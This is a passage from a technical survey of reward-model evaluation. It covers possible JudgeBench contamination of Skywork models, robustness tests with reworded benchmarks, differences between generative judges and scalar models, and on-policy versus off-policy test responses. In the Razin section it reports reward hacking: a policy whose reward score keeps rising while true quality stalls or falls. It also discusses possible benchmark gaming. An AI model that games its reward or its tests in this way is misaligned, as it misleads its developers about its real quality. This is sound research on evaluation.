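The Llama 3.1 8B version averaged 6.4 points more than the Qwen3 8B version trained on the same pairs, and Wang thought the Llama model's earlier training might also have contributed to contamination. He reports a larger gap of 13.4 points on RM-Bench, but that figure matches the difference between the Qwen model and the 40M model, so it apparently includes the effect of the extra data. The Llama model's advantage could also have arisen without contamination, since Malik and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 Instruct models made strong reward models in their experiments.

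Without access to the data, Wang tested indirectly. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge items based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", probably to make answers easy to extract. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Every response still contained its answer, so a reward model that scored the content should have done equally well.

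| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy | After the deletion | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40M pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

All five models lost accuracy, so the deletion probably made the items somewhat harder for any reward model. The 40M model's additional loss of about 8 points still needs explaining. After the deletion, it went from 5.8 points ahead of the model with the same base and less data to 3.2 points behind it.

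With so few items, chance could explain the difference between the two models, but this is unlikely. The 40M model got 21 fewer items right after the deletion, and its sibling got 7 fewer. Wang's table doesn't report separately how many items each model gained and lost. If neither model gained any, the difference of 14 is 2.8 standard errors, assuming the two models' changes are unrelated. If each gained five and lost five more, it is 2.1 standard errors.

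The result is good evidence that the 40M model depended on JudgeBench's format more than related models did. It is weaker evidence that the model was trained on JudgeBench items, because other training data with the same repeated-letter instruction could have had the same effect. Wang concluded that the model had "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark. His test covers one part of one benchmark, so it doesn't show that the model's RewardBench or RM-Bench scores are inflated.

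It doesn't discredit the rest of the series either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the series, which lost only 4.6 points, leads the published RewardBench 2 table. Copied prompts can hardly explain that lead, because most of that benchmark's prompts were unreleased until June 2025.

Wang also complained that the Skywork report did not test whether the models improved a policy. A later version of the paper claims strong downstream performance, and the work appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. Good training results would answer that complaint, but they would not show how much of the benchmark scores came from familiarity with the tests.

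### Rewording the benchmark

Wang's method of changing something irrelevant and measuring the drop in performance also works on a whole benchmark. In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change the correct order. Some changes follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the responses. Others imitate ordinary noise, including paraphrases by a language model, typing errors and repeated translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to particular subjects. In Python pairs, for instance, the researchers shortened variable names or added the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs.

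They tested eleven leading models, including scalar reward models, generative judges and GPT-4o, and found that scores fell substantially across all types and sizes. The scalar model with the best original score lost first place among the seven scalar models under 18 of the 28 changes.

RewardBench's math pairs contain another shortcut besides the difference in length. Every chosen solution has its final answer in a box, and every rejected one has it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case. A reward model could have learned to favour boxed answers from any collection of math solutions, without seeing RewardBench.

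Wu and colleagues also measured how much their paraphrase training helps. They trained a standard reward model and a paraphrase-trained one on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations.

| RewardBench category | Standard model: original pairs | Standard model: altered pairs | Paraphrase-trained model: original pairs | Paraphrase-trained model: altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
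| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The standard model's biggest loss was in Reasoning. Its preference data did not specifically cover code or mathematics, so memorized benchmark pairs are an unlikely cause. A reward model can be sensitive to wording simply because it learned from too few kinds of text, so brittleness does not prove contamination. Some changes also make the task harder for every model. Xiao and Cheng found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, a loss as large as that of some deliberately contaminated models. A loss suggests memorization only if it is much larger than a comparable clean model's, and *reWordBench* has no reward models known to be clean.

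In the table, the paraphrase-trained model scored 1.7 to 5.7 points lower than the standard model on the original pairs in all four categories. A developer selecting by RewardBench score would have discarded it, even though using it in alignment led to better outputs.

### Whether contamination changes the order

Inflated scores distort comparisons between models only if some models gain more than others. Xiao and Cheng tested this for general language models by ranking 47 public models on 3,691 items from four common benchmarks, once with the original wording and once with paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an individual advantage on the original wording that was confirmed on newly written items.

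The method could detect contamination. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the ranking for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the worst-affected model dropped 17 places when scored on paraphrased problems. In a simulation, the overall order changed little until half the models had an advantage of about 16 points on half the items.

The same may be true of reward models, because Preference 700K, Nectar and the Skywork sets all overlap with RewardBench, and many of that leaderboard's top models are closely related. When nearly every entry has been exposed to the benchmark's data, all the scores rise together.

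But the finding probably doesn't extend to the top of a reward model leaderboard. The 47 language models range from small to very large, so a few points of uneven inflation rarely change their order. Leading reward models are often less than a point apart, so the same inflation could change which one ranks first even if the correlation across all models stayed close to 1. Reward models also tend to be contaminated differently. General language models pick up test items from web text that many developers use, whereas a reward model gets most of its exposure from fine-tuning on a preference set that its developer chose, which makes it more like the deliberately contaminated models than the public ones.

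The audit also cannot detect selection overfitting. If a developer tunes a model to GSM8K's style of question, its score on the paraphrases will rise too, so the two rankings will agree and both will favour that model. For reward models, the most direct evidence of such tuning is that scores on the old and new RewardBench agree less for outside models than for the models Malik and colleagues trained. They read this as possible "metric capture", which is plausible. But the models they trained all used the same loss and two sources of preference data, so two tests would probably order them similarly. Outside models differ in many more ways, so their scores could diverge even if nobody tuned to the older test.

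### Remedies

A private test set prevents copying if its operator keeps it secret. Wang gives Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard as an example. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults like RewardBench's boxed answers. And it doesn't prevent selection overfitting if developers can submit unlimited variants and see each score, so the operator would also have to limit submissions.

Openness labels require much less work. The flag that Ai2 added after the Skywork case applies only to models whose training data is known, so a developer can avoid it by not disclosing that data. Wang compares this to the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper, where buyers who can't judge quality drive honest sellers away. He proposes labelling every entry as open-source, open-weight or closed-source. The labels wouldn't correct any scores, but readers would know which ones they could investigate.

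New prompts prevent contamination only until someone trains on them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. This limits what the base model could have seen, but a later preference dataset might still contain the benchmark data. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a benchmark built from the validation splits of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training. This offers less protection when someone gathers 40 million pairs from dozens of public collections, because they may not know which split each pair came from.

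Xiao and Cheng recommend publishing a second ranking based on paraphrased items. A benchmark maker could go further by releasing half of the items for inspection and keeping the other half, made in the same way, private. A model that had memorized the public half would do noticeably worse on the private one. This split would not expose a model tuned to the benchmark's style, because it would do well on both halves. Only a test built by other methods would reveal that tuning.

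## Ranking generative judges and scalar reward models together

Generative judges and scalar reward models would perform different tasks even on a secret, newly written test. Of the 21 leading models in the RewardBench 2 table by Malik and colleagues, 15 give each response a score and six are language models acting as judges. Ranking them together assumes that the benchmark measures both kinds alike, but choices about how to run a judge can change its score by more than the gap between neighbouring entries.

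### One item, several procedures

Suppose a benchmark item has one chosen and three rejected responses. What happens next depends on the entry.

| Entry | Input | Output | Runs needed for four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | prompt and one response | a number | 4 |
| DPO model | prompt and one response, given to the trained model and its reference model | the difference between two log-probabilities | 8 |
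| Judge that rates | prompt and one response | a written rating, such as 7 out of 10 | 4 |
| Judge that picks | prompt and all four responses | the name of the best one | 1 |
| Judge that compares | prompt and two responses | a preference, or sometimes a tie | 6 for all pairs, 12 in both orders |

For a DPO model, the reference model can change which response wins. Suppose the trained model gives response A a log-probability of −40 and response B −30, while the reference model gives them −46 and −33. Subtracting the reference model's values gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 3, so A wins. Without the reference model, B would win because the trained model is more likely to write it. Lambert and colleagues could therefore test a DPO model only when its reference model was available.

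DPO models also performed unevenly on the original RewardBench. Tülu 2 DPO 70B averaged 79.0% on the four main categories but got 52.8% on the older preference test sets, where the six top-ranked entries scored 71 to 75%. None of the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2 is a DPO model.

### Response order

A judge that reads two responses together may favour whichever comes first, a tendency called position bias. Scalar and DPO models can't have this bias, because they score each response separately.

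Suppose two generative judges and a scalar reward model each reliably pick the better response in 60% of pairs. On the other 40%, one judge always picks the response shown first, the other picks at random each time it is run, and the scalar model's scores are no better than chance.

| Entry | Chosen response always first | Random order, one verdict | Both orders, must be right twice |
|---|---|---|---|
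| Judge that falls back on the first response | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge that guesses afresh | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Scalar model | 80% | 80% | 80% |

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule close to the one in the last column. Judges compare each pair in both orders and get credit if they pick the correct response both times, or once with a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. Scalar models simply score each response.

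The rule makes sense for anyone who relies on a judge, since a verdict that changes with the order of the responses is of little use. But it removes many lucky guesses from the judges' scores and none from the scalar models'. Tan and colleagues compare judges with a 50% baseline, and describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than guessing. A judge that guessed independently in each order and never declared a tie would average only 25%. GPT-4o is well above that level, while JudgeLM-7B is close to it at 25.1%.

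Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B both score 64.3% on JudgeBench. Ignoring ties, a judge's average accuracy over the two orders of each pair equals its JudgeBench score plus half the share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order. If Claude's verdict changed on 20% of pairs, its average accuracy would be about 74%, ten points above the scalar model's.

Other researchers don't always follow the JudgeBench rule. In their 2026 paper on fast and slow thinking, Wu and colleagues appear to count each order separately, since their breakdown of JudgeBench results covers 700 verdicts on 350 pairs. Their main table lists their own model at 73.0% and another judge, J1-Llama-8B, at 42.0%. The 42.0% is well below chance for single verdicts, so it may come from the stricter JudgeBench rule.

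### Tied ratings

Scalar models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but a judge with a ten-point scale often does. Suppose a judge rates 100 pairs, scoring the chosen response higher than the rejected one in 64, lower in 16 and the same in 20. Its accuracy depends on how the benchmark treats the ties.

| Tie rule | Judge's accuracy | Compared with a scalar model at 72% |
|---|---|---|
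| A tie earns nothing | 64% | 8 points behind |
| A tie earns half a point | 74% | 2 points ahead |
| Ties don't count as items | 80% | 8 points ahead |

Half credit is the fairest of these rules for pairs. It gives the judge the score it would get on average by breaking ties at random, which a developer could also do when using the judge to select responses. Giving no credit penalizes a judge for scoring two responses equally when it can't separate them, while a scalar model that can't separate them either gets half of such pairs right by chance. Leaving ties out excludes hard pairs from the judge's score.

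Lambert and colleagues state that a tie earns no credit in the original RewardBench. RewardBench 2 gives a judge partial credit when the correct response ties for the highest rating: 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. Malik and colleagues found that judges tended to give several responses to the same prompt equal ratings, so this rule affects real scores.

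Zhou and Li give no credit for ties in RMGAP, their benchmark of style preferences. They ran the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge in four ways.

| How Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four picked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, which uses the probability of specific tokens as the score | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| EndoRM, another method based on token probabilities | 61.3% | 37.2% |
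| Ranking all four responses in one answer | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Rating each response alone | 43.8% | 20.0% |

The ratings did worse than random guessing on both measures, probably in large part because of ties. Token probabilities vary continuously, so they avoid most ties. The first and last rows use the same underlying model, so the 23-point difference between them comes entirely from the procedure.

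### Prompts, reasoning and missing verdicts

Malik and colleagues run every judge in two ways, once to pick the best of four responses and once to rate each response from 1 to 10. They report each judge's better result because nobody has settled on the best way to prompt a judge.

This gives judges a second chance that scalar models don't get. If both procedures were equally good and their errors were unrelated, reporting the better result would add about 0.6 points on average to a score with a standard error of 1.1. This small advantage could still change the order of closely ranked models. But when one procedure really is better, reporting its score shows developers what they could achieve by using it.

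A judge's score also depends on its prompt. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 50.9% when Tan and colleagues asked only for a preference. It scored 56.6% when they used a prompt from Arena-Hard, a test of chat models, and had the judge write its own answer before comparing the two responses. The amount of reasoning had a larger effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low setting, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. A leaderboard entry that gives only the model's name therefore omits the prompt and reasoning setting, which can each change the score by several points.

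Repeated sampling can also improve a judge's accuracy. If a judge had an independent 70% chance of being right each time it judged a pair, a majority vote over five attempts would be right 84% of the time. Real gains are smaller, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same pair.

Some judges also fail to give a usable verdict. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning alone, and it often reached no definite verdict on JudgeBench, where it scored 55.1%. Adding an earlier training stage that taught it to give quick preferences raised its score to 69.4%. Evaluators have to decide how to count missing verdicts, as they do with ties. A judge that answers 90% of the time, and is right in 90% of those answers, scores 81% if missing verdicts count as wrong and 86% if they earn half credit. Malik and colleagues note that the safety filters of commercial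 models may also have interfered with some of RewardBench 2's safety items.

### JudgeBench's pairs and results

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognize a correct answer to a hard question. Tan and colleagues took questions with answers that a program can check from MMLU-Pro (knowledge), LiveBench (reasoning and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, they differ less in style.

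The automatic checks marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so judges could have used format to pick the answer marked correct. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the answers again and removed those on which the two checks disagreed. This left 350 pairs.

The table shows results for five judges using the Arena-Hard prompt and for the best scalar model that Tan and colleagues tested. The last column is the simple average of the four subject scores.

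| Entry | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Math (56) | Coding (42) | All pairs | Subject average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high setting | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 | 86.2 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
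| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 59.8 |

When JudgeBench came out in October 2024, the best reasoning model, o1-preview, led the best scalar model by 11 points. The later o3-mini increased the lead to nearly 17 points. The difference was greatest in coding, where four of the five scalar models scored exactly 50% and o3-mini got every pair right.

Judges usually picked the correct answer in a pair about as often as they answered the questions correctly themselves. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly and judged 56.6% of pairs correctly, and Claude's two figures were also nearly equal. This helps explain why reasoning models did so well. In coding, however, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but chose the working program in only 64.3% of pairs.

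The pairs also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because Tan and colleagues selected questions that it answered unreliably. When they built 270 pairs from Claude's answers instead, Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o came first with 53.9%. The ranking of these two judges therefore depended on which one wrote the responses.

JudgeBench rankings also depend on how scores are averaged. The official score is a micro average, which counts every pair equally. A macro average counts every subject equally, so one coding pair has nearly four times the weight of one knowledge pair. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang noticed that the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper used the macro average, which put the 40M Skywork model at about 83%, behind o3-mini's 86.2%. Wang measured the Skywork model's micro average at 82%, ahead of o3-mini's 80.9%.

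By that count, a scalar model had closed the gap by July 2025, but its score fell sharply when Wang removed an irrelevant instruction from JudgeBench prompts. Wu and colleagues list a related model whose score is less doubtful, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, at 73.4%. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge scored 72.4% when it reasoned about every pair, so reasoning alone doesn't put a small judge ahead of a good scalar model. None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026, so the best judges may now lead by much more.

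A missing category can distort an average even more. In Lambert and colleagues' paper, the judge Prometheus-8x7B has no result for the older preference test sets, so its overall score of 75.3 is the average of the other four categories. The next six models in the table all beat it on those four categories and rank lower only because their overall scores include the older test sets, on which they did badly.

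### What a joint ranking is good for

Someone choosing a tool to label data or compare chatbots may only want to know which one is right most often. A joint ranking shows this for the items in the benchmark, if the procedures are comparable. It can also show relative strengths that separate lists would hide. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8% in math, 12 points above the best scalar model. But in the Focus domain, which tests whether a response answers the request, it scores 80.5%, the lowest of the 21 leading models.

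A developer who wants to train or sample from a policy also has to consider how much computation the evaluator needs. Wu and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU. It took 0.12 seconds to give a preference without reasoning and about 26 seconds with reasoning. A judge that compares two responses at a time needs at least 15 comparisons to find the best of 16. That would take about six and a half minutes if it reasoned about one pair after another, whereas a scalar model of similar size could score all 16 responses in about two seconds. More hardware would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

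PPO also needs a number for each response, which a judge that only compares pairs doesn't supply. A developer could use the share of comparisons that a response wins, but this requires more comparisons. Ratings from 1 to 10 are easier to use, although tied ratings don't train the policy to favor one response over another.

A judge's pairwise preferences can also form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The winner of a knockout contest then depends on which responses are compared first. A scalar model can't produce a cycle, because its scores put all the responses in a single order.

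Rewording a prompt can also change a judge's ranking, as Zhou and Li found with Qwen3-235B. When judges ranked all four responses in one answer, Qwen2.5-7B kept the same ranking across rewordings in only 1.6% of cases, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 in 10.1%. Consistency rose to 34.6% for Qwen2.5-7B with the verifier method and to 42.3% for DeepSeek with separate ratings. Both were still below the 58% of the most accurate scalar model. Much of the instability therefore comes from the procedure, and using a larger model doesn't eliminate the instability. High consistency doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that always preferred the longest response would score 100%.

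### Combining quick scores with reasoning

Wu and colleagues combine the two approaches in one model, F/S-RM. Given a prompt and two responses, it first produces a quick preference from its probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B". It then reasons in writing only if two measures of confidence are both low. One is the gap between the two probabilities. The other falls when the model gives too much probability to other tokens.

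The table compares three ways of running the 8-billion-parameter version with a scalar model built on the same base, Qwen3-8B.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM, quick preference only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 | 0.12 s |
| F/S-RM, reasons when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 | 19.1 s |
| F/S-RM, always reasons | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 | 26.1 s |
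| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 | not timed |

Letting the model reason only when it was unsure preserved average accuracy and cut the time taken by 27%. The saving was 44% on RewardBench but under 10% on the harder JudgeBench, where the model was rarely confident.

The Skywork model's average is only about a point lower than F/S-RM's, though it doesn't write out reasoning. But Skywork trained it on roughly a thousand times as many preference pairs as the 20,000 examples that Wu and colleagues used. Reasoning may partly make up for a lack of training data, but it takes more computation for every verdict. The averages also don't show that F/S-RM leads by five points on RM-Bench, while the Skywork model is ahead on the other two tests.

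Wu and colleagues argue that better decisions about when to reason could improve the results further. On JudgeBench, at least one of the two preferences, quick or reasoned, was correct in 90.3% of cases, compared with about 72% for reasoning alone. But two methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would also reach 90.3%, and many of their correct verdicts could be lucky guesses. No selection rule could reliably pick out those guesses, so the achievable improvement is probably much smaller than that gap suggests.

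## Benchmark responses compared with the responses seen in training

The fifth premise behind a leaderboard rank is that a benchmark's prepared responses are similar enough to the policy's own that a reward model good at judging the prepared ones will also be good at judging the policy's.

One formula covers both cases. If $r$ is the reward model and $r^*$ is true quality, accuracy is

$$\text{acc}(P,D) = \Pr_{x\sim P,\;(y,y')\sim D(x)}\Big[\,r \text{ and } r^* \text{ put } y \text{ and } y' \text{ in the same order}\,\Big]$$

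$P$ is the source of the prompts and $D$ is the source of the response pairs. A benchmark's makers fix both when they publish it. At step $t$ of training, $P$ is the developer's own set of training prompts, and both responses come from the current policy $\pi_t$. Such responses are called on-policy, and all others are off-policy. A benchmark therefore reports a single accuracy, while the reward model's accuracy in training changes at every step as the policy changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can be misleading when the benchmark's prompts or responses differ substantially from those in training.

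Benchmark prompts can differ from training prompts in subject and difficulty. For example, RewardBench 2 has no coding domain, so a developer training a coding assistant has to assume that a reward model's skill in other subjects carries over to code.

The benchmark responses also come from different models than the responses seen in training. *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating policies from existing data, lists some of the models whose answers appear in RewardBench 2, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral 7B and several versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all from 2024. A new policy may respond in ways that none of these models did. Malik and colleagues found that it also matters whether the reward model and the policy were derived from the same model.

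The gap in quality between responses can also be wider in a benchmark than in training. RewardBench's AlpacaEval Easy subset compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, but two answers from one policy to the same prompt are usually much closer in quality.

Training changes the policy, so even a test made from the policy's own responses goes out of date as soon as training begins. Best-of-n selection doesn't have this problem, because it leaves the policy unchanged.

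### From 95% accuracy to near chance

A difference in quality range between benchmark responses and those seen in training can alone make a good benchmark score uninformative. Suppose a reward model scores each response as its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two responses whose true qualities differ by $d$, the model ranks them correctly with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The quality gaps below are invented.

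| Pair | Gap in true quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model against weak model | 2.33 | 95% |
| Strong model against average model | 1.00 | 76% |
| Two similar models | 0.50 | 64% |
| Two answers from one policy | 0.10 | 53% |

The reward model is the same in every row. A mistake in the last row lowers quality by only 0.1, but such mistakes matter because a policy improves by making its better answers more likely than its worse ones, and here the differences between them are all small. If the quality of the policy's answers has a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect judge picking the best of 16 would raise quality by about 0.18, while this reward model would raise it by about 0.02.

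Real errors are not independent. Two answers from one policy often share a style, and a reward model that overrates that style overrates both answers, so part of the error cancels. Accuracy on close pairs can therefore be higher than in the table.

### Ten reward models, each used as the gold standard

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the results of optimization and which kinds of test set predict them best. Nobody can ask people for their true preferences on millions of responses, so they used gold reward models, whose scores they treated as the true human preferences.

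The researchers combined public datasets into 112,400 preference pairs, held some back for validation, and made ten versions of the training set with different shares of the labels flipped. They arranged the flips so that a version with 10% of its labels flipped and one with 25% would disagree on 15% of pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on each version to produce ten reward models, then optimized a policy, also starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, against each one. Each reward model served as the gold model once, with the other nine as imperfect proxies. This gave 90 combinations of gold and proxy models from only ten sets of optimized policies.

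Policy regret is the quality lost by optimizing against a proxy instead of the gold model. Wen and colleagues estimated it with the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is a policy's average score from the gold model, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy averages 2.0, optimizing against the gold model raises this to 5.0, and optimizing against a proxy raises it to 4.1. The ratio is 0.7. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative ratio means optimizing against the proxy made the policy worse.

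They measured accuracy as how often the proxy and gold models agreed on RewardBench's pairs, so they did not use the benchmark's own labels. For best-of-n, they sampled 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with no drift penalty.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

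The Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of values, and the reciprocal rank depends on where the most accurate proxy's policy ranks among the nine. Picking a proxy at random would give an average reciprocal rank of about 0.31. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide, more so for best-of-n than for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75. But they also found that proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. This finding matters for leaderboards because their top entries are often nearly tied.

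The correlation also depends on how the reward models differ. In another best-of-n test, it was much lower among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among those built from different Qwen2.5 base models and trained on the same data.

PPO results also varied with the drift penalty. As the penalty rose from 0 to 0.05, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.67, but the reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy fell from 0.52 to 0.40. The main experiment used the same reward models with zero penalty, yet its correlation was 0.61, not 0.48. Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference, so gaps of about 0.1 between their PPO correlations may mean little.

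### Which test sets predicted regret

Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of one model at a time and recalculated the correlation. If off-policy responses were the main weakness of benchmarks, replacing them with the policy's own should have raised it.

| Source of the test responses | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mix | 0.753 | 0.610 |
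| Llama 3 8B, the starting policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n and the highest for PPO. The advantage for PPO is about 0.04, roughly the size of the variation between repeated draws of the test responses.

The quality of the responses mattered more. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by gold score, divided them into bins, and drew the chosen and rejected responses from different bins. The most predictive pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-n and a good response against a middling one for PPO, so no single quality range suits both uses. The researchers suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards responses with high gold scores, so the proxy has to order good responses correctly. This explanation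 is plausible but untested, and it is a little surprising that middling responses matter so much for best-of-n, which keeps one response out of 1,280.

Differences in the subject of the prompts had a clearer effect on best-of-n. Accuracy on math pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on math prompts, while accuracy on the other four categories correlated at 0.34 or less. But this pattern disappeared under PPO, where math results correlated less with math accuracy (0.15) than with safety accuracy (0.31). Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's behaviour on others.

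They also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones of the same kind. Rewording had little effect on the best-of-n correlation, but the PPO correlation fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew. So a benchmark that covers the right subjects can still lose some predictive value because its prompts differ from the developer's.

Adding responses to each prompt helped slightly. Using five responses per prompt instead of two, and calculating accuracy over all ten possible pairs, raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, especially for small test sets. But labels cost money, and ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. With a fixed budget of noisy comparisons, extra responses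 still helped to predict best-of-n results, though the gains shrank quickly, and they did not significantly help to predict PPO results.

### Accuracy and random error

Wen and colleagues also asked how much accuracy should reveal if a proxy's errors were purely random. They assumed that true quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$. On average, a policy that gains one point of proxy score then gains only $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$ points of true quality. They calculated the link to accuracy numerically, but it simplifies to

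$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where $a$ is accuracy on random pairs. About 90% of the gain is real at an accuracy of 90%, half at 75%, and a tenth at 60%. The formula also shows why accuracy isn't a property of the reward model alone. If the errors stay the same and the responses become more alike, $\sigma_r$ shrinks and accuracy falls.

In the best-of-n experiments, some proxies were far from this curve. With one of the gold models, heavier selection eventually lowered the gold score for nearly every proxy. Independent random errors of this kind can't cause such a drop, because they only make the true gain smaller. The proxies must have systematically overrated some of the responses they scored highest, and average accuracy on ordinary pairs can easily miss such errors.

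### Whether off-policy responses are the problem

Here, replacing other models' responses with the policy's own helped little, if at all, and the original RewardBench pairs predicted best-of-n results better than any single model's responses did. This is evidence against the idea that benchmarks fail simply because they use other models' responses.

The experiment probably understates how much it matters which model wrote the responses, though. Its gold and proxy models shared a base model and most of their training labels, and differed only in how many labels the researchers had flipped. Nothing in this design would make a proxy disagree with the gold model more about Qwen's writing than about Llama's. Reward models can disagree with people in that way, for example when they have learned to favour GPT-4's style. The policy's own test responses also came from its starting point, so the experiment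 tested the effect of authorship but not the effect of the policy drifting from that point.

Razin and colleagues created a larger difference between on-policy and off-policy skill. They trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, varying the share of training prompts paired with the policy's own responses. The other prompts had responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, the gold model, supplied all the labels.

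| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A leaderboard based on UltraFeedback would rank the last of the five models first, although it is the worst at ordering the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's reward score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The result isn't due to accuracy alone, because the five models also differed in how widely they spread their scores over the policy's responses, which separately affects training speed.

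The two studies are compatible. Both Wen's proxies and Razin's models were imperfect everywhere, but only Razin's were trained on clearly different kinds of text. Off-policy tests are most likely to mislead when some entries were trained on responses much more like the benchmark's than others were. A developer can't tell from the score whether this has happened.

### How drift magnifies errors

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model's accuracy on the data it learned from doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the optimized policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Its argument resembles fitting a straight line to a curve. The line that fits best between 0 and 1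 is not the best one between 3 and 4, and more points between 0 and 1 won't change that.

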